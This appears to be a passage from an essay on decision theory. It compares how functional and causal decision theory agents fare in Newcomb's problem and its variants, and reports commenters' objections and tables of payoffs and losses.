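Everybody should take the $1,000. An FDT agent normally takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so she gets $1,000 here, while a CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

The defender argues that FDT loses only because Omicron deceives the simulated agent. She thinks she is facing Newcomb's problem, but her choice will determine what Omicron pays. If she knew this, she would take both boxes, and the real agent would get $1,001,000. The defender would exclude problems in which an agent is wrong about what simulations she might be in. If predictors may deceive people, any theory can win somewhere. For example, a theory that always does the opposite of what CDT recommends will win if someone lies about which option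 pays $10.

If readers want to include such cases, the defender proposes weighting each problem and adding up the results. Newcomb's Revenge has a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, where the box is filled if the agent would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, the mirror image of a predictor who pays followers of CDT is one who pays followers of FDT.

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
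|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If mirror-image problems get equal weight, the last four rows cancel and FDT leads because of Newcomb's problem. A critic can't cancel that row by adding a problem whose predictor fills the opaque box for agents he expects to take both boxes in that same problem. An FDT agent would then take both boxes and get $1,001,000, the same as a CDT agent. As one commenter put it, FDT doesn't seem to have a matching failure, because its followers start two-boxing as soon as one-boxing is clearly a bad decision.

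The argument's weak point is its assumption that Revenge and Apology are equally common. The only support for this is that their descriptions are similar. If Revenge is more common than Apology by even slightly more than the frequency of Newcomb's problem, CDT agents do better overall.

Another commenter asked how the simulated agent could know what she was deciding without knowing that she was a simulation. The defender answered that she knows only that she might be one, and conceded that this has a drawback. Suppose the boxes in a small version of Newcomb's problem hold $1 and $1,000, and an agent may also face a version of Revenge with $1 million and $1 billion. An FDT agent in the small problem might be the simulation for the large one, so she takes both boxes. The theory therefore gives no answer to the small problem without a list of the problems that agents might face and a weight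 for each.

Given such a list and the sums in the table, an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if 999 times the frequency of Newcomb's problem plus 1,000 times the frequency of Apology is greater than 1,000 times the frequency of Revenge. One-boxers finish ahead of two-boxers on those three problems under the same condition, so she never does worse on them than a CDT agent if her list is accurate. A commenter doubted that an AI system, the kind of agent most likely to meet simulators, could safely assume that its own list is accurate.

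Another objection was that the two theories do not disagree under the defender's rules. If a CDT agent thinks she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, so she too takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog had rejected this reasoning. He argued that he knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. He also argued that if he were the simulation, he would have no selfish reason to care what the real agent gets.

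Some commenters disputed the word "fair". One wrote that on another reasonable definition the prisoner's dilemma is fair but Newcomb's problem is clearly unfair. This commenter reasoned that usefulness is a causal notion, so the predictor punishes exactly those agents who choose the most useful option. Another thought, much as Schwarz had, that each theory could define fairness by its own kind of dependence, but that none of these definitions makes Newcomb's problem unfair in itself.

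Someone objected that everyone agrees which outcomes are better, such as not dying in a desert. The commenter who had called Newcomb's problem unfair replied by asking whether they meant the outcome of a single decision or of using a procedure generally. He thought that CDT says which action is most rational in a particular situation, and FDT which procedure is most rational across all situations. His distinction is close to Greene's choice about what to vary, but he treats the theories as answers to different questions.

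The defender also argued that FDT wins in ordinary life, because people constantly decide whom to trust by guessing how others will act later. An employer hires someone only if she thinks he won't slack off, and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem rescues the man only if she thinks he will pay. One commenter objected that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver, because she predicts his behavior by reading his face rather than running his algorithm. If that is right, weighing problems by how common they are helps FDT less than its defenders expect.

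### Eight losses compared

The table applies the tests to cases from the whole debate. An option counts as better for the loser if another agent who took it would have done better, taking into account any forecast of that agent's own choice. "Success" is Greene's test, read literally. "Mirror images" is the defender's test, which counts a loss against a theory unless a matching problem gives that theory the same advantage. The table omits the likelihood test because it counts every loss that some agents avoid, weighted by how often agents meet the problem.

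Problem 1 passes the mirror-image test because the version aimed at CDT gives TDT no comparable advantage. But Skalse's boxes have a mirror image, since whoever fills them can do so according to what a rival theory permits instead.

| Loss | Does any agent win? | Did the loser have a better option? | Tests that count the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus: the traveller's life | No | No | None |
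| Death in Damascus: the $1,000 fare | Yes, anyone who stays keeps it | Yes, staying | Voluntary loss, success, mirror images |
| Ahmed's coin: the chance of survival that a CDT agent refuses | Yes, half of those who buy the coin live | Yes, buying the coin | Success, mirror images |
| Discrimination: the $1,000,000 that a TDT agent misses | Yes, anyone who doesn't run TDT | No | None |
| Problem 1: the $1,000 that a TDT agent misses | Yes, CDT and EDT agents | Yes, both boxes, though TDT doesn't recommend it | Success, mirror images |
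| Skalse's boxes: the $1,000 that a follower of X misses | Yes, a rival who takes the other box | Yes, the other box, though following X doesn't guarantee it | Success |
| Newcomb's Revenge: the $1,000,000 that an FDT agent misses | Yes, anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | No, she already takes the $1,000 | Success |
| The $1 boxes: the $0.25 that a CDT agent loses on average | Yes, anyone who buys nothing avoids the loss | Yes, buying nothing | Voluntary loss, success, mirror images |
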